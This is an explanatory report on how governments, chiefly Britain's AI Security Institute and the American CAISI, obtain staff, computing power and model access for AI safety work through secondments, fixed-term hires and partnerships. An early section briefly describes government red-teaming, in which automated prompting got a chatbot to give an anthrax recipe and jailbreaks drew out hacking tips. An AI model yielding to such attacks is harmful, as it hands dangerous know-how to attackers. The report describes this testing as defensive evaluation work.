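# Public-private partnerships for AI safety research and the supply of trained people: secondments, scholarships and their limits

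## What public AI safety work needs and who holds it

Governments use public-private partnerships for AI safety research to obtain the people, computing power and model access they need to study advanced AI systems. A handful of companies build the most capable systems and employ many of the people who understand them best. Since 2023, governments including those of Britain, the United States, Japan, France, India and Australia have set up public institutes to examine these systems themselves. Companies hold most of what this work requires, so the institutes borrow their staff, hire their researchers for a few years, accept donated computing power and ask for early access to models. Governments also pay students to train in relevant fields, hoping that some will later work in the public sector.

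### What the work consists of

Much public AI safety work consists of testing models for abilities that would help someone carry out a cyberattack, make a chemical or biological weapon or do other grave harm. Testers set a model tasks of known difficulty and record how many it completes. On cyber tasks suited to an apprentice, success rose from under 9 per cent in 2023 to around 50 per cent in 2025, according to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a summary of two years of British government tests. It was published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which housed Britain's testing institute until July 2026. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star, reports that by spring 2026 the same testers had moved on to a 32-step attack on a corporate network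 that would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours. They found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could finish it much faster.

Companies train their models to refuse harmful requests, and a different kind of test tries to get past the refusals. The Star describes four experts in London asking a chatbot for the ingredients of anthrax. When it refused, they used their own algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions and prompts until it gave them a recipe. Members of the same team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from what was then OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. They pass such findings to the company, which tries to fix the weakness and reports back. Progress is measured by how long the safeguards take to break. Between two generations of models, the time the British team took to find a "universal jailbreak" (a general way round a model's safety rules) rose from minutes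 to several hours, though DSIT adds that some form of bypass still worked on every system tested. This measure depends heavily on the testers' skill, because a weak team may fail to break even poor safeguards and report them as strong.

Testing only finds faults, while research on making models behave as intended addresses their causes. This research covers alignment (getting a model to do what its developers and users mean it to do) and control (keeping a model in check even if alignment has partly failed). In a letter to the prime minister in November 2026, the British institute wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

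### The British and American institutes

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. Its stated purpose is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. It tests models before and after release, researches safeguards, alignment and control, and has more than £15 million in grants for outside researchers. When Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, he abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*. AISI had over 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 advanced models, according to the department's last annual report (DSIT, 2026).

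The AI Security Institute (AISI) reports a budget of £66 million per financial year, which is roughly consistent with the official accounts. DSIT reports £240 million for AISI within a research settlement that runs from 2026–27 to 2029–30, an average of £60 million a year. The department's table of spending by main area has no line for AISI, however, so both figures are budgets rather than recorded spending. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced a further £120 million without specifying a period. Spread over the same four years, it would raise the average to £90 million a year.

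The American counterpart is part of the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It evaluates advanced models for safety and capability and manages the government's voluntary testing agreements with developers. It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, as it did in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, split across two years, brings this year's total to about $15 million, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

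Published comparisons of the two budgets disagree, probably because of the loan. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) puts the American allocation at about one-eighth of the British budget, while Transformer reports that AISI has almost six times the American funding. At recent exchange rates £66 million is about $88 million, which is close to six times $15 million and nearly nine times $10 million. Transformer also reports that AISI has more than three times the staff, which suggests that CAISI employs a few dozen people. CAISI currently has no permanent director. Jay Obernolte, the Republican congressman behind a bill that would give CAISI $20 million a year, told a hearing that the real need was closer to $100 million.

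Neither institute can make a company do anything. AISI has no regulatory powers, and Transformer notes that nobody in the federal government or at the leading developers has a legal duty to listen to the American centre. The state has more power than its testers. The Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, in 2026, but its testing centre had only a peripheral part in the decision. In Britain, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked the AI minister in a September letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient or whether the government was considering statutory requirements. At the end of November, in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the prime minister was still asking companies to be transparent, and he offered them AISI's help with independent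 evaluation.

AISI has no power over AI companies, but it is useful to them. By Transformer's reading, OpenAI's published documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that the American centre found. Companies have a reason to keep inviting a tester that finds things they missed, but only as long as it has good people, enough computing power and something to test.

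### Staff, computing power and access

The people who run public testing mostly gained their expertise elsewhere. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, led the governance team at OpenAI, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Paul Christiano, head of AI safety at the American centre, used to lead alignment work at OpenAI. Peter Wallich, a former AISI adviser interviewed in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, says that safety headcount and investment at public institutions are not growing as fast as private AI research. He also says that "many more" people work on advancing what models can do than on preventing catastrophic risk, though he gives no ratio. The case that companies hold most of the expertise therefore rests more on where the institutes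 recruit, and on the gap between AISI's £145,000 pay ceiling below senior level and company packages worth millions, than on headcounts.

Computing power matters because a test's result depends on how much of it the tester uses. A model given more time or more attempts at a problem can succeed where it would otherwise have failed. AISI warned in July 2026 that lower-budget tests can lead developers and policymakers to underestimate a model, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

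On paper, Britain is better supplied with computing than with any other input. The AI Security Institute has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing, including a supercomputing programme that is still under way. That programme could be delayed. DSIT underspent its 2025–26 capital budget for AI by £21.3 million because of the supercomputer project, nearly three times what CAISI receives from Congress in a year. But a public supercomputer can run a model only if the testers have its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The leading American models are closed and run on machines that the developer owns or rents. An outside tester sends questions in and gets answers back, so even a government with a large supercomputer uses company computing when it tests them.

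Company contributions can be large compared with public budgets. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised a new British AI Biosecurity Lab up to £200 million in model credits, which are prepaid use of their models. HM Treasury is putting in £100 million. The credits come to about three times AISI's annual budget, but the £200 million figure is based on the companies' own prices, and supplying the credits may cost them much less.

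Companies control access to their models more completely than any other resource this work needs. AISI has agreements with the major developers, but The Star reports that its researchers are not told how the top models are trained. This hampers alignment research more than testing. Agreements can also fail for reasons outside both parties' control. The US government blocked foreign testers for part of 2026, a block that Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reported as over in October.

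Without permission, testers can still examine closed models after release, as paying customers, and they can download open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. The AI Security Institute has measured how far open models lag behind closed ones in cyberattacks. Two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the lag was six to ten months. So early access, at least for cyber tests, gives roughly half a year's warning, and that lead has been shrinking.

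### Moving experts and training new ones

Governments use a fairly small set of arrangements to fill these gaps.

| Arrangement | How it works |
|---|---|
| Secondment | A worker joins a host organisation for a time and works under its direction, while the home organisation remains the employer. |
| Detail | The US federal term for a temporary assignment to another organisation without a change of employer. |
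| Fixed-term appointment | Government employs someone directly for a set period, after that person has resigned or taken leave from a previous employer. |
| Jointly funded grant | Government and a company or charity both pay for research, usually by outside scientists. |
| In-kind contribution | A company gives computing credits, software, staff time or model access instead of money. |
| Pre-deployment access | A company lets an outside tester examine a model before release. |
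| Service scholarship | Government pays for a student's education, and the student must later work for government for a set time or repay the money. |

Moving existing experts through secondments, details and fixed-term appointments is far faster than creating new ones through scholarships and other training. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it kept from the public for fear of what it could do to computer networks. AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access for safety testing, and it released its findings six days after the announcement. Only people who already knew how to do such tests could have worked that fast.

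If AISI were three testers short, secondments or fixed-term appointments might fill the gap within months, in time for the next important model. But an employer would have to agree or a candidate would have to resign, and Wallich describes security clearance as lengthy and sometimes closed to experts who haven't lived in Britain for long. AISI has piloted a quicker hiring route, known as "Class Approvals", to save some of the time. A student who began a two-year master's degree in the autumn of 2026 will finish in 2028, and a doctoral student around 2030. DSIT reported in December 2025 that the length of some cyber tasks AI systems can complete unaided was doubling roughly every eight months. At that rate, the tasks would be eight times as long by the time the master's student graduated.

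Short courses are quicker but serve another purpose. Training that Wallich developed with an AISI colleague has reached more than 400 civil servants and gives them a basic understanding of what advanced models can do. This may help officials read test reports, but it will not teach them to do the testing themselves.

Moving experts between organisations does not increase their total number. If a secondee comes from a company's own safety team, the public gain is partly offset by a loss to safety work inside the company. Training can increase the total, but only under two conditions. The first is additionality, the part of a programme's result that would not have happened without it. A scholarship adds nobody if its holder would have taken the same degree and job anyway. The second is absorptive capacity, the number of new people that existing jobs, supervisors and budgets can put to use.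 An institute of a few dozen people cannot take on a hundred graduates in one year, however good they are.

Experts who come from companies also bring financial ties. Many hold deferred compensation, which is pay, usually in company shares, that the employer has promised for a later date. The standard remedy for a conflict of interest is recusal, which means that an official withdraws from a decision in which he or she has a personal stake. Recusal works poorly when the official's whole job is to judge a former employer and its rivals.

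### Telling safety work from other AI partnerships

Many programmes that governments present as AI partnerships modernise public services and do no safety research. For example, in June 2025 DSIT announced a strategic partnership with Google Cloud to replace outdated government IT systems and train up to 100,000 civil servants in digital and AI skills by 2030. AISI has a separate memorandum on safety research with Google DeepMind, which belongs to the same corporate group.

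A workable test is to count an arrangement as safety work if its success would produce new knowledge about the dangerous abilities, safeguards or behaviour of AI models, or would give the people who produce such knowledge staff, computing power or access. An arrangement whose success would mean a shorter hospital queue or a faster planning office does not count, however worthwhile. This test excludes the UK government's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*.

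Some cases are less clear. The AI Biosecurity Lab will use AI to detect biological threats, a danger that AI may increase, but detecting a pathogen doesn't show how a model behaves. The lab therefore fails the test, even though HM Treasury lists it under AI security and the companies' credits are a good example of an in-kind contribution. A £60 million procurement scheme in the same package covers both health care and AI security, and only the security share would pass. Scholarships are even harder to classify. Most pay for degrees in broad subjects such as computer science or cybersecurity, so whether they contribute to AI safety depends on the jobs the graduates take.

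## How a secondment from a company to government works

A secondment is based on an agreement between the company that employs the worker, the department that will direct the work, and the worker. The worker does not have to resign, and the department does not have to create a permanent post. The British government issues a standard template, the Civil Service's *Secondment Agreement*, with guidance for managers. The template has a 2020 copyright date and covers most of what a company and a department have to settle. The parties are free to change it, and in practice they normally start from the company's own draft. Several of the template's clauses suit an accountant lent to a ministry far better than an engineer lent by an AI company to a body that tests AI.

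### From the request to the first day

Suppose AISI wants to borrow a security engineer from an AI company for twelve months to build sandboxes, which are computer environments where testers can run a model without letting it reach anything outside. AISI could advertise the posting. The guidance also allows it to approach the engineer directly if the engineer has very specialised skills and the employer agrees. Either way, managers need approval to recruit from outside. Under the guidance, the recruitment freeze then in force applied even to secondees who cost the department nothing.

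The host manager then assesses the engineer against the needs of the job and explains how long the secondment lasts, what it pays and that no permanent post is on offer. Since 2024, the Digital Secondments Programme has invited companies to lend technologists to departments for six to twelve months. Applicants send in a CV, declare their outside interests and state whether they earn more than £97,000, according to Government Digital and Data's *Digital Secondments Programme Brochure* (2024). Outside interests include shareholdings and any overlap between the home job and the government one. Some are incompatible with Civil Service work, so an application from an AI company could easily fail at this point.

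Secondees go through the same pre-appointment checks as permanent recruits, except that the Civil Service's nationality rules do not apply to someone who remains employed by an outside organisation. This exemption could help an institute that wants foreign researchers, though probably not by much, because they would still need security clearance.

### Who directs, who pays and who owns the work

Once the posting starts, the engineer takes daily instructions from the department, in this case from an AISI manager, and stops working for the company except where the agreement allows it, such as for training days. The company still decides on pay rises and bonuses, handles discipline and writes the performance review, with comments from the department. The company's control over pay and reviews hardly matters for the accountant, but it matters more for someone whose findings could delay the company's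 next product.

The company continues to pay the salary, benefits and pension contributions. In the template, the department pays the company a fixed sum every month or quarter to cover basic salary and pension, plus value added tax (VAT), because for tax purposes it is buying a service. The guidance advises departments not to reimburse bonuses. Actual terms vary. The Civil Service careers site includes national insurance and other contractual entitlements among the costs usually reimbursed, while the DSIT Fellowship, a scheme of part-time secondments, reimburses employers only up to the equivalent civil service pay band.

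The department may not require the engineer to disclose the company's secrets, and the company may never ask for the department's. The first rule limits the value of a secondment for AI safety, because a secondee who knows how a company trains its top models may not be able to tell AISI. The engineer can bring general skill, such as knowing how sandboxes tend to fail, but not details of the employer's systems. The second rule is hard to enforce, because an engineer who has watched AISI test a rival's unreleased model will return to the company with a good idea of the model's strengths, even if a contract forbids passing that on.

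The oddest clause in the template covers ownership. A company that hosts a civil servant owns whatever the secondee produces, but a company employee seconded to a department owns the intellectual property in their own work, and the department gets an irrevocable licence to use it. If an engineer wrote a new tool for getting past a model's safeguards, AISI could use it for ever but could stop the engineer from licensing it to someone else only through the confidentiality rules. At the end of the posting the engineer would also have to hand over all documents and delete every electronic copy, and so might own the tool but have no copy of it. The individual must also compensate the department if the work infringes anyone else's rights, which is a serious personal risk for an engineer who reuses an employer's code. The drafters recommend legal advice where a secondee is likely to produce something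 valuable, as nearly every secondee in AI testing would be.

Either employer can end the secondment early by giving notice (the template suggests a month), or immediately if a conflict of interest becomes unmanageable. Under the guidance, an urgent business need at the company is an acceptable reason for ending it early. A company could therefore recall its engineer in the middle of an important test without breaking any promise.

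When the posting ends as planned, the engineer returns to their old job and all sides review the posting against its objectives. The Business Appointment Rules, which limit what people may do after leaving government, can apply for up to two years. Government Digital and Data does not normally ask for an application from a secondee who returns to the same role, because the secondment agreement should already have dealt with the risks. The department promises not to try to hire the secondee away from the company during the posting and for an agreed period afterwards. AISI therefore could not offer the engineer a job directly, but it could hire them through a general recruitment campaign.

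### What a secondment costs the public

This example uses invented numbers to show how much depends on the split. An engineer has a basic salary of £200,000, and the company adds £20,000 in pension contributions and £300,000 in bonus and shares. The posting is full-time for a year, and the department spends £30,000 of its own on vetting, equipment and a manager's time. The example leaves out national insurance and assumes VAT of 20 per cent on whatever the department pays the company.

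| Company's share of salary and pension | Department pays company | VAT | Department's own costs | Total from department's budget | Net cost to the public | Cost left with company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | £0 | £0 | £30,000 | £30,000 | £30,000 | £520,000 |
| Half | £110,000 | £22,000 | £30,000 | £162,000 | £140,000 | £410,000 |
| None | £220,000 | £44,000 | £30,000 | £294,000 | £250,000 | £300,000 |

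The two totals differ because the department pays VAT to the company, which passes it on to the tax authority. This costs the public nothing overall, but unless the department can reclaim the tax, a fully reimbursed secondee costs its budget £44,000 more than they cost the public.

Even when the department reimburses the whole salary, the company still pays £300,000, more than the department does. The template leaves bonuses and shares with the employer, and at AI companies these can be most of a person's pay. A company that lends a senior engineer therefore always pays part of the engineer's compensation itself, and it will want a reason to do so. A cap on reimbursement, like the one in the DSIT Fellowship, increases the company's share, although DSIT advertises the scheme to employers as an opportunity for "zero-cost professional development". If the equivalent civil service band came to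 £110,000, the engineer's case would match the middle row of the table.

Even a free secondee costs the department money. It spends most of the £30,000 at the start, so if the company recalled the engineer after three months, AISI would have paid £10,000 a month for someone who was only beginning to be useful.

### The law in Britain

The Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 requires departments to choose civil servants on merit, after a fair and open competition. The Civil Service Commission, the independent body that enforces this, can make exceptions. Exception 3 in the Commission's *Recruitment Principles 2018* lets a department take a secondee from outside the Civil Service for up to two years without a competition. The Commission's *Exceptions* page still listed it in August 2026.

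Departments can use Exception 3 for most jobs without the Commission's approval. They need approval beforehand if the posting will exceed two years, if the same person had another exceptional appointment within the past twelve months, or if the job is at director level. They also need it if the secondee earns at least a director's minimum salary, whatever the grade of the job and whoever pays. That minimum was £88,000 in March 2018 and had probably since risen to about £97,000, the figure used in a question on the Digital Secondments form. Almost any engineer seconded from a leading AI company would earn enough to require approval.

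The Civil Service Commission's *Review into appointments by exception delegated to departments* (2024) reports that the Commission received 403 requests to approve exceptional appointments in 2023–24, 55 per cent of them for secondments. In one example, close to the engineer imagined above, a department needed a systems engineer who understood sandboxing and systems that run untrusted code. It had nobody suitable and could not match industry salaries, so it used Exception 3. A secondment avoids the pay problem because the worker stays on the home employer's terms, and this may be its greatest attraction for an institute that recruits from AI companies.

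### The law in the United States

American law makes it much harder for the government to borrow staff from a company. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets federal agencies exchange staff with state and local governments, universities and certain non-profit organisations, but it excludes for-profit companies, as the Department of Defense's *Public-Private Talent Exchange (PPTE) Program Questions/Answers* (2021) confirms. Under the Act, a federal agency can therefore borrow a professor who studies how to control AI models, but not a former student who does the same research at OpenAI.

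In 2016 Congress allowed companies to exchange staff with the federal government, but only with the Department of Defense. Under section 1599g of title 10 of the US Code, the private organisation and the employee must both agree to the exchange. The department's *Information Paper* (2025) sets out the terms. An assignment lasts from three months to two years and can be extended to four years in total. Defence officials must hold a permanent post at grade 12 or above on the federal pay scale, have finished their probation and be experts in their field. Private participants must also be experts, and small businesses must supply at least a fifth of them each year.

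Each side keeps paying its own people. A company that lends an engineer bears the whole salary, as in the top row of the table, and may not recover the money through the price of a federal contract. The law also bars private participants from supervising defence employees and from doing "inherently governmental" work, a legal term for functions reserved to officials. Before starting, participants disclose their finances, take ethics training and sign a statement that bars them from matters related to their own company.

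An engineer seconded from a company to government has no further obligations afterwards, but an official seconded to a company must return to government service. A defence employee who spends a year at a company must then work for the government for two years, and must repay the department the full expenses of the assignment if they break the agreement without good reason.

Sources differ on who qualifies. The Partnership for Public Service's *Trading Places Appendix 1* (2021) lists grade 13 as the minimum for officials and limits private participants to mid-career people with a secret-level clearance and a salary of at most $172,500. Neither of the department's own papers mentions a salary cap. Such a cap would exclude many of the people an AI tester would most want on secondment.

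The more important limit for AI safety is that CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, so it cannot use the defence exchange. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act doesn't cover the companies whose models CAISI tests. Congress has passed so few laws allowing exchanges with companies that agencies have little practical opportunity to share staff with them, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *The Benefits, Challenges and Potential of Federal Public-Private Talent Exchanges*. The federal government usually hires technologists for fixed terms instead, as the US Tech Force does.

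### Schemes in operation

The best-documented British scheme, Industry 100, places company staff in the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber security. According to the NCSC, it had 160 participants in October 2025, 43 of whom had joined that year. They work there between one day a month and one day a week, hold security clearance and stay on their employers' payroll.

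The figure of 160 secondees overstates how much labour the scheme supplies. If all of them came in one day a week, they would do the work of 32 full-time staff, and at one day a month, about eight. The centre reports that hosts rated more than 80 per cent of secondees as valuable, highly valuable or indispensable. That is encouraging, but the hosts were judging people they had agreed to take and who cost them no salary, and the centre offers no comparison with what the same teams would have achieved without them. The scheme's strength is probably the range of expertise it brings in. An energy company's engineer who visits once a fortnight can tell the centre what attacks look like from inside a power network, which the centre would struggle to learn by hiring.

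The Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces British competition law, borrows lawyers from private firms for about six months at a time. It reported twelve such secondees for April to September 2025 in the Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025). The Digital Secondments Programme reported one secondee, but it may have had more because these lists leave out people on lower pay.

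Some secondments have involved work related to AI safety. An academic from the University of Plymouth joined a government team on AI risk part-time and moved with the work to AISI, where she helped develop ways to measure AI harms. The DSIT Fellowship's 2026–27 round included a Frontier AI Fellow in the Government Office for Science, who would support AISI-led work on risk and resilience. The prime minister abolished DSIT, which had recruited the fellows, before they were due to start in autumn 2026.

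Companies have also lent staff to policy teams. The British technology firm Faculty, the Tony Blair Institute and the Ellison Institute of Technology each placed an employee in DSIT while the department was developing AI policy, according to openDemocracy's *Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute*. In one case, the Blair institute hired the senior civil servant who led the government's AI programme and immediately seconded them back to the same job. Exception 3 was written to bring in outside skills, but this secondment seems to have added none.

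### Why AI companies do not appear to lend testers

There appears to be no published case of an AI company seconding an employee to a government institute to test models. In Britain, such a posting would probably appear in public records, because an AI company's salary would be high enough to require approval from the Civil Service Commission, which publishes the appointments it approves at that level. All fifteen AISI entries in its list for April to September 2025 are temporary appointments, and none is a secondment. The closest candidate is a research scientist whom DSIT, AISI's parent department at the time, took on a 24-month secondment in December 2025 after an open competition. The Commission's *Exceptions at and above Pay Band 2* gives neither the scientist's team nor the home employer, which could equally be a university. The Commission also withholds some names for confidentiality,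 so an unpublicised case is possible.

The companies' agreements with the British government also emphasise joint work over secondments. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* provides for a possible information-sharing programme and joint safety research, but its section on technical exchange does not mention lending staff. The memorandum is voluntary and has no legal force. The AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* announces an agreement on shared data, joint publications and "dedicated work between our teams". Researchers can write a paper together without anyone moving to the other organisation, and this may suit both sides better than a secondment for studies of how models reason, one of the partnership's first topics.

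The small number of leading AI developers is a likely explanation. Industry 100 can draw on firms from every part of the economy, and if a secondee from one bank has to stay out of a case, the centre has plenty of other work. A secondee from a leading AI developer could not credibly test that developer's models, and the rules of the American defence exchange would forbid it. That would leave competitors' models, and a developer has good reason to refuse early access to an institute where a rival's employee sits in the testing team. AISI can't compel access, so by borrowing one good engineer it could lose access that is worth more to it than the engineer's work.

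This objection is much weaker for work that does not involve a particular company's model. An engineer who builds sandboxes, for example, does not need to see any test results. Cloud providers, security firms and universities also employ people with that skill, and a secondment from one of them would bring fewer complications than one from a model developer.

### What stays when the secondee leaves

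Secondments are a good way to transfer knowledge that nobody has written down. Someone who worked at a leading company last month knows which tools its engineers have dropped and which tests they no longer find useful. This knowledge goes out of date quickly in AI, so a former employee who left two years ago is a poor substitute. Secondees also bring their contacts, and these connections last after they return to the company. The NCSC credits its part-time secondees with "pivotal contributions" to a system for sharing data on cyber threats, a project that depends on people in government and industry knowing and trusting each other.

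Lasting skill is harder for an institution to gain through secondments, and there is a hint of this in British records. Of the eleven secondments in the January 2026 edition of the Civil Service Commission's monthly list, *Exceptions at and above Pay Band 2* (2026), five were extensions or included one. In December, the figure was six of sixteen. One plausible explanation is that departments often reach the end of a secondment with nobody ready to take over, though projects overrun for many other reasons too. In its 2024 review, the Commission told departments to include a succession plan whenever they ask for an exceptional appointment.

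If the engineer builds AISI's sandboxes alone, the institute ends the year with the sandboxes, the documents and a licence to use the code, but nobody who can rebuild them when the next model needs something different. If a permanent colleague works alongside the engineer all year, AISI keeps much of the skill, but an institute short of staff is the least likely to have a colleague to spare. The American rule against secondees supervising officials makes this harder, because a secondee who can't run a team has fewer chances to train it. Britain's rules are looser, and some digital secondees are offered posts as senior as deputy director.

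Sending officials to companies may build lasting skill in government better than bringing company staff in, because the person who learns stays in government. The US Department of Defense puts its returning employee back in the same or a similar job. Under the British template for outward secondments, the home department promises only to do its best to find a post at the same grade, and the guidance allows it to declare the returning official surplus. A British official who had spent a year inside an AI company could therefore return to no job, while the company pays several times as much.

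### Exchanges between governments

Testing institutes can also borrow staff from each other. On 25 May 2026 Britain and Australia signed a memorandum that will "open the door to staff exchanges" between their institutes, according to the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. Australia was then still setting up its institute, according to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026). In October 2026 Britain and Canada agreed to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, in a joint statement published by The St Kitts Nevis Observer. Neither announcement gives a number of posts, a budget or a starting date.

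The legal mechanics barely change for a foreign official, who also comes from outside the Civil Service, so Exception 3 should apply. The Commission's January list includes what looks like a precedent, a two-year "Office of Foreign Asset Control Secondee" at HM Treasury, apparently from the American office that enforces sanctions. Payment usually works the same way too. In exchanges within the British public sector, the host normally reimburses the salary while the secondee remains on the home organisation's headcount, according to the Civil Service's *GovXchange programme* guidance.

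An Australian official mostly avoids the commercial conflicts of interest that a company secondee has. The official has no shares in a model developer and no product to protect, so companies risk less by showing them an unreleased model. Britain and Canada have also agreed to share sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership that links them with the United States, Australia and New Zealand. A company secondee would be very unlikely to get the same access.

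These exchanges mainly spread testing skill that governments already have. Australia could gain a great deal, since a few months in London would show its new staff how an established team plans and runs a test. AISI would gain less at first and would lose some of its testers' time to teaching. Staff would not automatically keep their access to models when they moved. AISI's agreements are with the developers, and a British tester posted to Canberra would presumably need the developers' consent before examining an unreleased model there.

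## Hiring company staff for fixed terms

An engineer who leaves an AI company to join a government institute for two years has one employer, while a secondee has two. The institute sets the engineer's objectives, writes the performance review and would normally own any code the engineer produces. The old company can't recall the engineer when it gets busy. In the United States, a fixed-term appointee is an official and can run a team, whereas company secondees in the Department of Defense may not supervise officials. Rival developers have less reason to worry about a tester who has resigned from a competitor than about one the competitor still pays, although former employees may keep shares in their old company.

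Under direct employment, the worker also loses any pay the government won't match, which the company would cover in a secondment. The invented engineer in the secondment example earned £500,000 a year in salary, bonus and shares. On AISI's maximum salary below senior level, £145,000, the engineer's income would fall by £355,000. With about £21,600 in pension contributions and the same £30,000 in other costs, the engineer would cost AISI about £197,000 a year. That is less than the £250,000 net cost of a fully reimbursed secondment but far more than the £30,000 cost of a free one.

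### AISI's exemption from open competition

In 2024 AISI asked the Civil Service Commission for a faster way to hire than the open competition that British law normally requires. The people it wanted were used to starting a job about a week after applying, according to the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). Section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 allows the Commission to exempt an appointment from open competition if the needs of the Civil Service justify it, or if the appointment lets someone take part in a government employment scheme. AISI argued that the first ground applied because it had to set itself up quickly and could not find the technical skills elsewhere in government.

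The Commission and AISI then piloted "class approvals". Normally, a department that wants to make a highly paid appointment without a competition asks the Commission to approve a specific candidate. With a class approval, the Commission approves in advance a type of job and a way of selecting people for it. The department can then appoint anyone who meets the conditions without asking again.

The pilot began with a small number of posts. AISI had to put each candidate through several technical and behavioural interviews and regularly report the details of each appointee. The Commission publishes the names of most appointees paid or graded at director level or above. Once AISI had shown that it met the conditions, the Commission raised the number of exceptions that AISI's parent department could make. The Commission has since offered class approvals to other organisations.

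These safeguards check whether each recruit is good enough, but they can't show whether somebody better would have applied to an open advertisement. That matters less in a field with few qualified people, most of whom AISI's own researchers probably know of already. Much of the oversight also happens after people are appointed. In the Civil Service Commission's list for April to September 2025, six of the fifteen AISI appointments have the same notification date, 24 October, more than three weeks after the period ended. The favourable account of the pilot comes from the regulator that designed it, and omits how many people were hired and how many days each hire took. AISI's openly advertised jobs still involve a written application, a take-home exercise and four interviews, which would be hard to fit into a week.

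The same list is the best available evidence on whether AISI relies mainly on secondments or on temporary appointments. All fifteen AISI entries are temporary appointments under Exception 1. The eighteen entries from other programmes, which include competition lawyers, school improvement advisers and academics at the Foreign Office, are all secondments, so AISI was the only body on the list to employ its specialists directly.

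The list omits people below director-level pay and people who won their jobs in open competition. It does not give previous employers, so some of the fifteen people on it may have come from universities or charities. But temporary appointments also seem to have been common at lower grades. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Appointments by exception since 4 July 2024* (2024) counts sixteen appointments in July and August 2024, fifteen of them below the senior civil service. The department said many of its recent exceptions were technical staff joining AISI for short terms.

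All fifteen appointments in the 2025 list are for 24 months. They include the heads of testing and alignment, the chief information security officer and seven engineers, so AISI is using fixed-term contracts to fill jobs it will always need. Fifteen appointments in six months is a lot for an institute that had just over 100 technical staff in 2026. At that pace, about 60 people would be on these contracts at any one time, and AISI would have to replace or reappoint about 30 of them each year.

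### What AISI pays

The AI Security Institute (AISI) pays above normal civil service rates by adding a technical allowance to a base salary. The figures below come from its job advertisement *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, which closed at the end of August 2026. The last column applies the advertised pension rate of 28.97 per cent to the base salary.

| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total salary | Employer's pension contribution |
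|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 | £11,500 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 | £13,700 |
| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 | £17,900 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 | £21,600 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 | £21,600 |

The allowance makes up nearly half of the salary at level 7. It lets AISI pay an engineer £145,000 while keeping the base salary in a range familiar to other civil servants. It also saves money, because AISI pays pension contributions only on the base. Contributions on the whole £145,000 would be about £42,000 a year, almost twice the actual amount. Moving from level 6 to level 7 increases the allowance but not the pension.

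Even with the allowance, AISI pays far less than the leading AI companies, where packages can be worth millions. A researcher who gave up £1 million a year for a level 7 post would lose about £1.7 million over two years. Even a £300,000 package would be more than twice AISI's top rate of £145,000. The allowance probably makes more difference to people from universities, charities and smaller technology firms, for whom £145,000 may be a rise.

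AISI also offers benefits that are hard to find elsewhere, such as early access to models from several competing developers and freedom to do research without pressure to ship a product. Jennifer Anastasoff, who runs the Tech Talent Project, an American organisation that recruits technologists for government, disputes that pay alone keeps experienced people away. She told a conference in November 2026 that about 11,000 technologists had expressed interest through her organisation, according to MeriTalk. Expressing interest is not a commitment, so the figure doesn't show how many would accept a government salary. It does suggest that some agencies lose people who had already decided they could accept the pay.

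### How the US Tech Force works

The largest American scheme for hiring technologists on fixed terms is the US Tech Force, which the federal Office of Personnel Management launched in December 2025 to recruit about 1,000 people for two-year terms. They earn between $150,000 and $200,000 a year (roughly £112,000 to £150,000), according to Defense One's *After shedding thousands of feds, Trump admin's new 'Tech Force'* (2025). Most are early in their careers, so the United States is offering junior engineers about what AISI pays its experienced ones.

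The legal basis is Schedule A(r), a federal regulation that lets agencies appoint people in approved fellowship and exchange programmes outside the normal competitive system. The Department of Commerce, which houses CAISSI, sets out how this works there in *U.S. Tech Force Fellowship Program* (2026). An appointment lasts up to two years, and the department can extend it to a total of four. It can also end an appointment early for poor performance, completion of the project or "administrative reasons".

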